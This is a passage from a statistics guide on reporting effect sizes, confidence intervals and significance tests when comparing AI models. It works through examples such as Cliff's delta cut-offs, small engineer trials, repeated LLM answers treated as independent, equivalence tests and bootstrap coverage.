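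The cut-offs are Cohen's values for d in another form. Cohen had also described d by how much two normal curves fail to overlap. At a d of 0.5, 33 percent of the area that the curves cover together belongs to only one of them. Meissel and Yao interpret Cliff's delta as a percentage of non-overlap too, and use this as a "bridge" that makes a delta of 0.33 equivalent to a d of 0.50. The formula for Cohen's percentage is

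non-overlap = [2 × Φ(d/2) − 1] / Φ(d/2)

For d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this gives 0.148, 0.330 and 0.474, which match the cut-offs apart from a rounding difference in the first.

But Cliff's delta is a difference between two chances of winning, which is not the same as this percentage. For normal scores with equal spreads, its value is

δ = 2 × Φ(d/√2) − 1

| Label | Cohen's d | Delta at that d | Usual cut-off for delta | d needed to reach the cut-off |
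|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.474 | 0.90 |

Switching from d to delta therefore keeps Cohen's conventions but requires a larger effect for each label. With normal scores, a d of 0.55 is medium, but the corresponding delta is small.

The bridge also affects an example in which Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings of students at two schools. Delta is 0.12, which the bridge converts to a d of 0.16, while the d calculated directly from the ratings is 0.31. Meissel and Yao attribute the whole difference to the bias of d with such data. The normal formula converts the same delta to a d of 0.21, so about a third of the difference comes from the bridge.

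Other cut-offs are in use. Fiel Peres lists 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, from Vargha and Delaney, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are Cohen's values for correlations. The first set matches the correct conversion from d. A delta of 0.30 is medium under both sets but small under the usual cut-offs.

On every scale, the result still depends on what counts as one observation. For pass-or-fail answers, delta is the difference between the two success rates. C's 5-point lead over A therefore gives a negligible delta of 0.05 when each answer is one observation, but a large delta of 0.62 when each run is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares judge scores for models of neighbouring capability and averages the repeated scores for each of 30 scenarios before calculating delta's confidence interval. Averaging avoids treating repeated scores as independent,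 but it also removes noise, which tends to move delta further from zero.

### SafeLLM4SE

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a reporting standard for language models in software engineering that uses rank-based measures by default:

| Comparison | Significance test | Confidence interval | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Mann-Whitney U | Bootstrap interval for the difference | Cliff's delta |
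| Paired | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Paired bootstrap interval | Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation |

The *Mann-Whitney U test* checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The difference in the third column is normally between means, although Ortin allows medians for clearly skewed scores. The interval and the effect size can therefore point in opposite directions, as they would for the agent that was faster on four of five tasks, and reporting both would reveal the conflict.

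Ortin advises authors to use established guidelines when reporting the magnitude of rank-based effects, and gives the usual cut-offs for delta. He adds that these cut-offs are general guidelines and that an effect's relevance depends on the task, the metric and the application. The general objections to labels still apply. Several scales also exist, so a label such as "medium" is ambiguous unless the author states the cut-offs.

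His own case study shows that a label can add little to the measured difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder each ran the HumanEval programming benchmark at least 30 times, stopping once the 95% interval for the model's average success rate was no more than 1 percentage point wide. Gemini averaged 93.4 percent over 30 runs, and Qwen averaged 82.4 percent over 67. The difference was 10.97 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6.

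Every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run, so Cliff's delta was 1.0, its maximum. If the runs had varied by the same amount and the scores were roughly normal, a 6-point lead would have given a delta of 0.99. Delta is therefore almost the same here for a lead of 6, 11 or 30 points. This is a drawback of rank-based measures besides the difficulty of calculating them, which is the only one Meissel and Yao see.

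## Reporting effect sizes beside significance tests

With two groups of n observations each, the earlier formula linking d and t becomes

t = d × √(n / 2)

The result of a significance test therefore depends on both the size of a difference and the number of observations, and a reader can't separate the two from the p-value alone. In the invented example, B's lead over A has a d of 0.50, which is medium by Cohen's thresholds. With ten runs of each variant, t is only 0.50 × √5 = 1.12 and p is 0.28, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level. A d of 0.02 reaches that level with about 19,000 observations per group. If those observations are single pass-or-fail answers and about half of them pass, a d of 0.02 is a difference of one percentage point.

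| Observations per group | Smallest observed d with p < 0.05 | True d needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.29 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 19,200 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In *NLPStatTest*, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) simulated comparisons of two language-processing systems with 30 to 25,000 observations. The p-value approached zero as the sample grew if the systems really differed, but could fall anywhere between 0 and 1 at every sample size if they did not.

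When a p-value is close to 0.05, whether the result counts as significant can also depend on which version of the test is used. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models that differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. One version of the usual test gives p = 0.049 and another gives p = 0.054. To detect a true gap of 0.46 points with 80 percent power, the benchmark would need about twice as many items. The same ratio applies to any result near p = 0.05, where t is about 1.96. An 80 percent chance of detection requires an expected t of about 2.8, and the number of items needed grows with the square of t, so the ratio is (2.8 / 1.96)², or about 2.

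### A trial with six people in each group

A large d from a small study can be significant and still leave the size of the effect very uncertain. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of such a study. The paper is named after a system of AI agents that reads the logs of another agent's runs and writes a report on why that agent fails. The study compared one of the system's reports with one written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

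The researchers randomly split twelve professional software engineers between two reports, six to each, without telling them which system had written their report. Each engineer then had an hour and a half to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The researchers ran each improved agent three times on 100 new tasks and averaged the three scores.

| Report | Engineers | Mean score | Standard deviation between engineers |
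|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 6 | 57.4% | 3.7 points |
| Claude Code | 6 | 43.2% | 10.0 points |

The difference is 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 24.8. The t statistic is 3.27, p is 0.016 and d is 1.89. The approximate formula for the standard error of d gives an interval from about 0.5 to 3.3, so the true effect could be medium or far above Cohen's threshold for a large effect. The two groups also varied by very different amounts. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the Claude Code group alone gives a Glass's delta of 1.42.

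Manglik and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the choice of test or on one exceptional engineer. Twelve people can be divided into two groups of six in 924 ways, and only 12 of these produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.013. When the researchers left out each engineer in turn, p never rose above 0.048. These checks make it unlikely that chance alone produced the difference, but they do not make its size more certain.

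All six engineers in each group read the same report, so the trial compares only two reports. Another report from either system might have been more or less useful, a limitation Manglik and colleagues acknowledge.

In a second trial, 16 engineers, eight in each group, improved an agent for long professional tasks. The groups averaged 20.5 and 18.4 percent, a difference of 2.1 points, with d = 1.06 and p = 0.053. The effects in both trials are large by Cohen's thresholds, but the difference was about 14 of 100 tasks in the first trial and about 3 of 144 in the second.

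### Why significant results from small studies overstate effects

With six people per group, the first trial had 80 percent power only for a true d of about 1.8 or more. When power is low, a significant estimate of a real effect is usually too large, because only an overestimate can reach significance.

Suppose B really is 2 points better than A, and the standard deviation across runs is 4. With ten runs of each, a difference has to reach about 3.8 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in B's favour would be at least about 1.9 times the true gain. With 63 runs of each, a difference of 1.4 points is enough. About 80 percent of experiments would be significant, and the average estimate among those would be about 2.3 points, close to the true gain.

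The overestimation is greater with six observations per group. If the true d were 0.8, only about a quarter of such studies would be significant, and the significant ones would have an average d of about 1.8. The observed 1.89 would therefore be typical of significant studies this size even if the true effect were less than half as large. The trial may not have overestimated the effect, though, because a true d of 1.89 would make this result even more likely, and twelve people are too few to tell the two possibilities apart.

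A researcher who planned a replication around the observed d would again recruit about six people per group. If the true d is 0.8, the replication would fail about three times out of four. Planning for 0.8 instead takes 26 people per group.

Selecting results by significance exaggerates effect sizes. A developer who tries twenty prompts with three runs each and keeps only the significant improvements will overestimate most of the gains. Reporting every comparison removes this selection, as does running the chosen prompt again and reporting only the new runs.

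Calculating power from the observed effect does not reveal the problem, because this "observed power" only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50 percent. Kotawala warns against using observed power to judge whether a ranking is true. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting power, and their software can estimate it afterwards by resampling the observed scores. Power is more informative when researchers calculate it for an effect chosen independently of the results, as the trial's figure of 1.8 illustrates.

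### 190 answers to the same prompt

Language models make it easy to collect thousands of observations, but they may not be independent for the question at hand. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a questionnaire that about 600 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile had answered. Each model played a person from one of the three countries and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly that person would express an emotion, such as pride or guilt, in a situation such as doing well in an exam. The researchers repeated each prompt 190 times and treated every repeat as a participant, so that each country had about as many participants as in the human study.

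The paper reports an ANOVA for one model, from OpenAI, in which every interaction was significant. (An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, for example that pride depends on the situation more in one country than in another.) The largest F was 167,746. The paper describes eta-squared as consistently small for the interactions. Most of the values are below 0.05, but two of them, 0.352 and 0.176, are above the conventional threshold for a large effect. The larger one mostly reflects the obvious fact that people express pleasant emotions in good situations and unpleasant ones in bad situations.

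Statistical significance means little here. The weakest interaction has p = 0.005 but accounts for only about 0.002 percent of the variance. With 19 repeats instead of 190 and the same average ratings, F would fall from 8.05 to 0.8 and p would rise to about 0.37, but eta-squared would not change.

F is so large because the model gave almost the same rating on every repeat. Differences between repeats make up only 1.8 percent of the total variance, and the F-test compares each effect with this small amount. Ordinary eta-squared compares each effect with the total variance, which also includes the large differences between emotions and situations. One interaction has an eta-squared of 0.015 but a partial eta-squared, which leaves the other factors' variance out of the denominator, of 0.46, so a reader who saw only one of these values could call the effect either small or very large.

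The method for choosing 190 repeats has a related problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected 300 answers to one prompt, drew pairs of random samples from them, and tested whether the samples in each pair differed. They looked for the smallest sample size at which all 20 tests gave p-values above 0.05, and averaged that size across models and personas. But both samples came from the same 300 answers, so about 5 percent of the tests should be significant at any sample size. The chance that all 20 p-values are above 0.05 is about 36 percent whether each sample contains 50 answers or 200, so the criterion does not measure how stable the answers are.

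Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognised that their repeats were not like separate people, and replaced the ANOVA with Mann-Whitney tests and a measure of the distance between distributions. This handles the uneven ratings better, but the Mann-Whitney test also assumes independent observations. The 190 answers are a reasonable sample of how one model responds to one prompt, but they don't show how it would respond to another wording. The wording did matter. The original prompts were in Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean personas and in English for the American one, and when the researchers used English for all three, agreement with the human findings improved for all six models.

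### What dependence does to p-values and effect sizes

The trial with engineers avoided this mistake by averaging each engineer's three runs before testing. Readers can use its published variances to calculate what other choices would have produced.

| Treated as one observation | Observations per group | Raw difference | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | 6 | 14.2 points | 1.89 | 3.3 |
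| A run | 18 | 14.2 points | 1.90 | 5.7 |
| A graded task | 1,800 | 14.2 points | 0.29 | 8.6 |

If the researchers had treated each run as a separate observation, p would have fallen from 0.016 to about 0.000002, although no additional engineers had taken part. Cohen's d would have stayed almost the same, because 86 percent of the variance in run scores came from differences between engineers. Repeated runs of the same engineer's agent are therefore close to copies, and copying every score leaves the means and standard deviations nearly unchanged. But the confidence interval for d would have been far too narrow.

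Counting graded tasks also changes the standardizer, so d falls to 0.29. Only the raw difference is the same in every row. Reporting an effect size therefore doesn't protect against a wrong unit of analysis, and at best the effect size stays the same while the p-value becomes misleading.

Near-copies also distort omega-squared, because its correction for chance assumes that the within-group variation comes from independent observations. They increase F without adding evidence, so the formula subtracts too little and the result moves closer to the uncorrected eta-squared.

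The simplest remedy is to average the results within each independent unit. If averaging would discard something important, Krishnamachari recommends resampling whole units or fitting a model with a separate variance for each level. How researchers handle dependence can change their conclusions about a leaderboard. Kotawala compared the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions, and found that 4 of the 9 gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small to detect with 80 percent power. The number rose to 6 after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

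### What to report, and in what order

Krishnamachari recommends putting the estimated effect first and the significance test last. His example compares two ways of scheduling computing jobs:

1. The raw difference: average waiting time fell by 70 milliseconds.
2. The relative difference: a reduction of 62 percent.
3. The confidence interval for the difference: 45 to 95 milliseconds.
4. The conditions: a system at 80 percent of its capacity, with a few very large jobs.
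5. The test: p below 0.000001.

A reader can learn how large the improvement was and how uncertain that estimate is from the first three items, but not from the p-value alone.

A relative difference needs a stated baseline. An increase in accuracy from 60 to 65 percent means 8 percent more successes or 12.5 percent fewer failures. An increase from 98 to 99 percent means 1 percent more successes or half as many failures. Authors can avoid confusion by giving both original scores.

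An improvement can be larger under some conditions than others, and an average can hide the difference. In Krishnamachari's simulation, the better scheduling method saved 6 units of time when the system was lightly loaded and 71 when it was nearly full. For versions of an AI system, the conditions include the benchmark version, prompt, temperature, token budget, grading method and number of runs.

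Authors should also say how many runs they excluded and why. Krishnamachari advises writing down the exclusion rule before the experiment and never excluding a run because of its score. Variant D, from the section on Cohen's d, crashed in one run of ten. It averages 66 percent without that run and 61.4 percent with it. Authors should report the crash rate as a separate result, because it is the main reason not to use D.

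Authors who add a standardized effect size should give its formula, its standardizer and the unit of analysis. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two systems' scores differ by 0.0041 on average, and the differences on single test items have a standard deviation of 0.112, so the paired d is 0.037. Grouping the items into sets of 15 and comparing the sets' averages, as they do for machine translation, would raise d to about 0.14 if the items are independent. The t statistic would stay the same because there would be only one-fifteenth as many observations. Either value of d could be reported as "Cohen's d", so readers need to know the unit.

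An omega-squared should come with the full ANOVA table, including the sums of squares and degrees of freedom, so that readers can check the calculation and work out total or partial shares of variance themselves. The partial value of 0.46 in the emotion study is available only because Bhattacharyya and colleagues published their table.

### Correcting for several comparisons

Comparing three variants in pairs takes three tests, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For C against A, this gives 3 × 0.012 = 0.036, which is still below 0.05.

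Arawjo's software package, evalstats, offers Shaffer's method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's because it uses the logical links between comparisons. It still multiplies the smallest p-value by three. But if A and C differ, B cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. Their p-values therefore need no correction and stay at 0.11 for C against B and 0.28 for B against A. Bonferroni's method would raise them to 0.33 and 0.83.

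Confidence intervals also need a correction if readers will compare them with one another. To keep the chance of any error across the three pairs at 5% or less, each interval needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. The interval for C against A then runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points instead of 1.2 to 8.8. The estimates, 5 points and a d of 1.25, do not change.

Eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations, which gives 780 pairs to compare. For many tests, Krishnamachari prefers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Arawjo uses methods that limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is suitable for screening many prompts before a second round of tests, where a few false positives do little harm. Arawjo's methods are safer for announcing which variant is best. Either way, authors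 need to count all the comparisons they made, including any they didn't report.

### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest difference that would change a decision. The developer should set it from costs and benefits before seeing the data. Suppose a cheaper model would save 4 cents per task, and every failed task costs $2 of an employee's time. The saving pays for one additional failure in every 50 tasks, so the developer can accept a drop in the success rate of up to 2 percentage points.

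A nonsignificant difference does not show that the cheaper model meets this standard. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the models differ by too much and requires evidence that they don't. In the version Krishnamachari describes, the developer computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −2 and +2 points. If only a loss matters, the developer can use a *non-inferiority test*, which requires only that the whole interval lie above −2 points.

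The same margin is useful for interpreting an improvement. In the table, any difference of less than 2 points, in either direction, is assumed to be too small to justify a switch.

| 95% interval for new minus old (points) | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 to 5.8 (B − A) | No | Undecided: no gain, a trivial gain or a useful one |
| −1.2 to 1.0 | No | Equivalent for this decision |
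| 0.3 to 1.5 | Yes | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| 1.2 to 8.8 (C − A) | Yes | A real gain, probably useful but possibly too small |
| 2.5 to 6.5 | Yes | A useful gain |

The two nonsignificant results support very different decisions, as do the three significant ones.

Showing equivalence takes many observations. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and a margin of 2 points, a developer using a 95% confidence interval needs about 84 runs of each variant for an 80% chance of success, even if the two are exactly equal. Many statisticians use a 90% interval instead, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level and lowers the number to about 69. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 12 runs of each variant are enough for the 95% interval.

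As Lenth's objection to standard effect sizes implies, developers should set the margin in percentage points, not in d.

An equivalence test also assumes that the scores are unbiased. Arawjo gives a synthetic example in which a developer tells an AI system to write more plainly and a judge model scores 60 pairs of answers, each answer out of 25. The average change is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the two versions would pass as equivalent with a margin of 1.2 points. But the judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the plainer answers are shorter. Scoring more pairs would only have narrowed the interval around a biased estimate. After a correction based on human ratings of 15 items per version, the plain version scores 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human ratings had been high (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect),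 so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the bias.

### Where current guides disagree

Recent guides recommend reporting the difference with its interval and comparing variants on the same items whenever possible, but they disagree about how to calculate the interval and how few observations are acceptable.

| Guide | Small samples | Intervals and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamachari | At least 10 runs, preferably 30 | Bootstrap intervals by default, t intervals below about 8 observations |
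| Arawjo | No statistics below 15 items | No bootstrap intervals below 100 items |
| Kotawala | Report how many items the observed gap would require | McNemar's test for paired passes and failures |
| Zhu and colleagues | Plan the number of items with a power analysis | Choose the test after checking the shape of the data |
| Wang | Average repeated answers to each question | Standard errors of paired differences |

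The sources disagree most about the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data. Krishnamachari prefers it because it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and it is the default in the SafeLLM4SE standard. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases with fewer than 100 items. For paired passes and failures, none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended 95 percent coverage even with 100 items.

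One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses real data from eight prompts for sorting users' messages, each run on 120 messages. The simulation repeatedly drew 20 of those messages to mimic a small test set. Choosing the prompt with the highest score gave a suboptimal one 43 percent of the time. A standard bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts in 88 percent of draws instead of 95 percent. When the bootstrap intervals were corrected for comparing all 28 pairs, at least one still missed the true difference in about 90 percent of draws.

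The evalstats package instead uses the Bonett-Price interval, which adjusts the counts of passes and failures slightly to work better in small samples. At least one of these intervals missed the true value in only 0.6 percent of draws, far below the permitted 5 percent. This caution makes it harder to rule out a bad prompt with a small test set. The package ruled out the worst prompt in only 3 percent of draws with 20 messages, compared with 97 percent with 80. A developer with 20 messages will usually learn only that the test set is too small to choose a prompt.

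The guides disagree partly because they use different kinds of observations. Krishnamachari's are usually averages over whole runs, which tend to be smoother than the single passes, failures and ratings that Arawjo simulates. But bootstrap intervals are somewhat too narrow even with smooth data. For C against A, with ten runs each, the bootstrap interval would run from about 1.7 to 8.3 points, while the t interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8. If the scores are normal, the bootstrap interval would contain the true difference about 92 percent of the time. The second trial of diagnostic reports, with eight engineers per group, shows the same discrepancy: the bootstrap interval of 0.3 to 3.8 points excludes zero, but all three significance tests give p-values above 0.05. With around ten roughly normal run scores, the t interval is the better choice.

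The guides differ mainly in what they emphasize about paired data. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's paired test, which uses only the items that one model solves and the other does not. Wang adds that averaging can matter as much as pairing. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. Pairing by item put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each item's results over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

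Pairing also makes it easier to miscalculate the sample size. For success rates of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3 between the models' answers, a paired test needs 1,028 items for 80 percent power. Kotawala describes a shortcut, based on Cohen's h, that gives only 515. It multiplies 7.85/h² by one minus the correlation, but it should use 15.7/h² because both models' scores vary. Kotawala attributes the 7.85 to Cohen's textbook, although Cohen's own sample size of 63 per group for a medium h matches 15.7/h².

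The guides also differ on what counts as the sample. Krishnamachari treats a run as the default unit for simulations, while Wang argues that for most benchmarks the questions are the sample. If one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, a different set of questions could easily reverse their order, even if both models answer consistently. The choice corresponds to NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and a report has to state whether its interval covers new runs, new questions or both.

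### A model write-up

For the invented example, a complete report of the main comparison could read:

> Variant C solved 65.0 percent of the benchmark's items and variant A solved 60.0 percent, a difference of 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.8). Variant C had 12.5 percent fewer failures. Each variant completed ten independent runs on the same items, with the same settings and token budget, and the analysis includes every run. The standard deviation between runs was 4.0 points for each variant, which gives a Cohen's d of 1.25 over runs (95% interval 0.3 to 2.2, pooled standard deviation). An independent t-test gave t(18) = 2.80 and p = 0.012, or 0.036 after Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. Across variants A, B and C, omega-squared was 0.16 (90% interval 0.01 to 0.39), with F(2, 27) = 3.96 and p = 0.03. These results apply to new runs on the same items and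 may not generalize to new items.

The raw difference is the number a developer can weigh against price and the cost of failures. Its confidence interval shows that the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 9. The d of 1.25 expresses the gain relative to the variation between runs, and implies that a single run of C would beat a single run of A about 81 percent of the time. The p-value shows that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, and the corrected value accounts for the two other comparisons. Omega-squared estimates the share of the variation between runs that is associated with the choice among these three variants, but its interval is too wide for close comparison with other studies. The ANOVA table and the results for the other two pairs belong beside this paragraph.

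If a gain must be at least 2 points to justify switching, these data are not enough to decide, because the interval begins at 1.2. If the true gain is 5 points, the developer would need about 28 runs of each variant for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gain exceeds 2 points.
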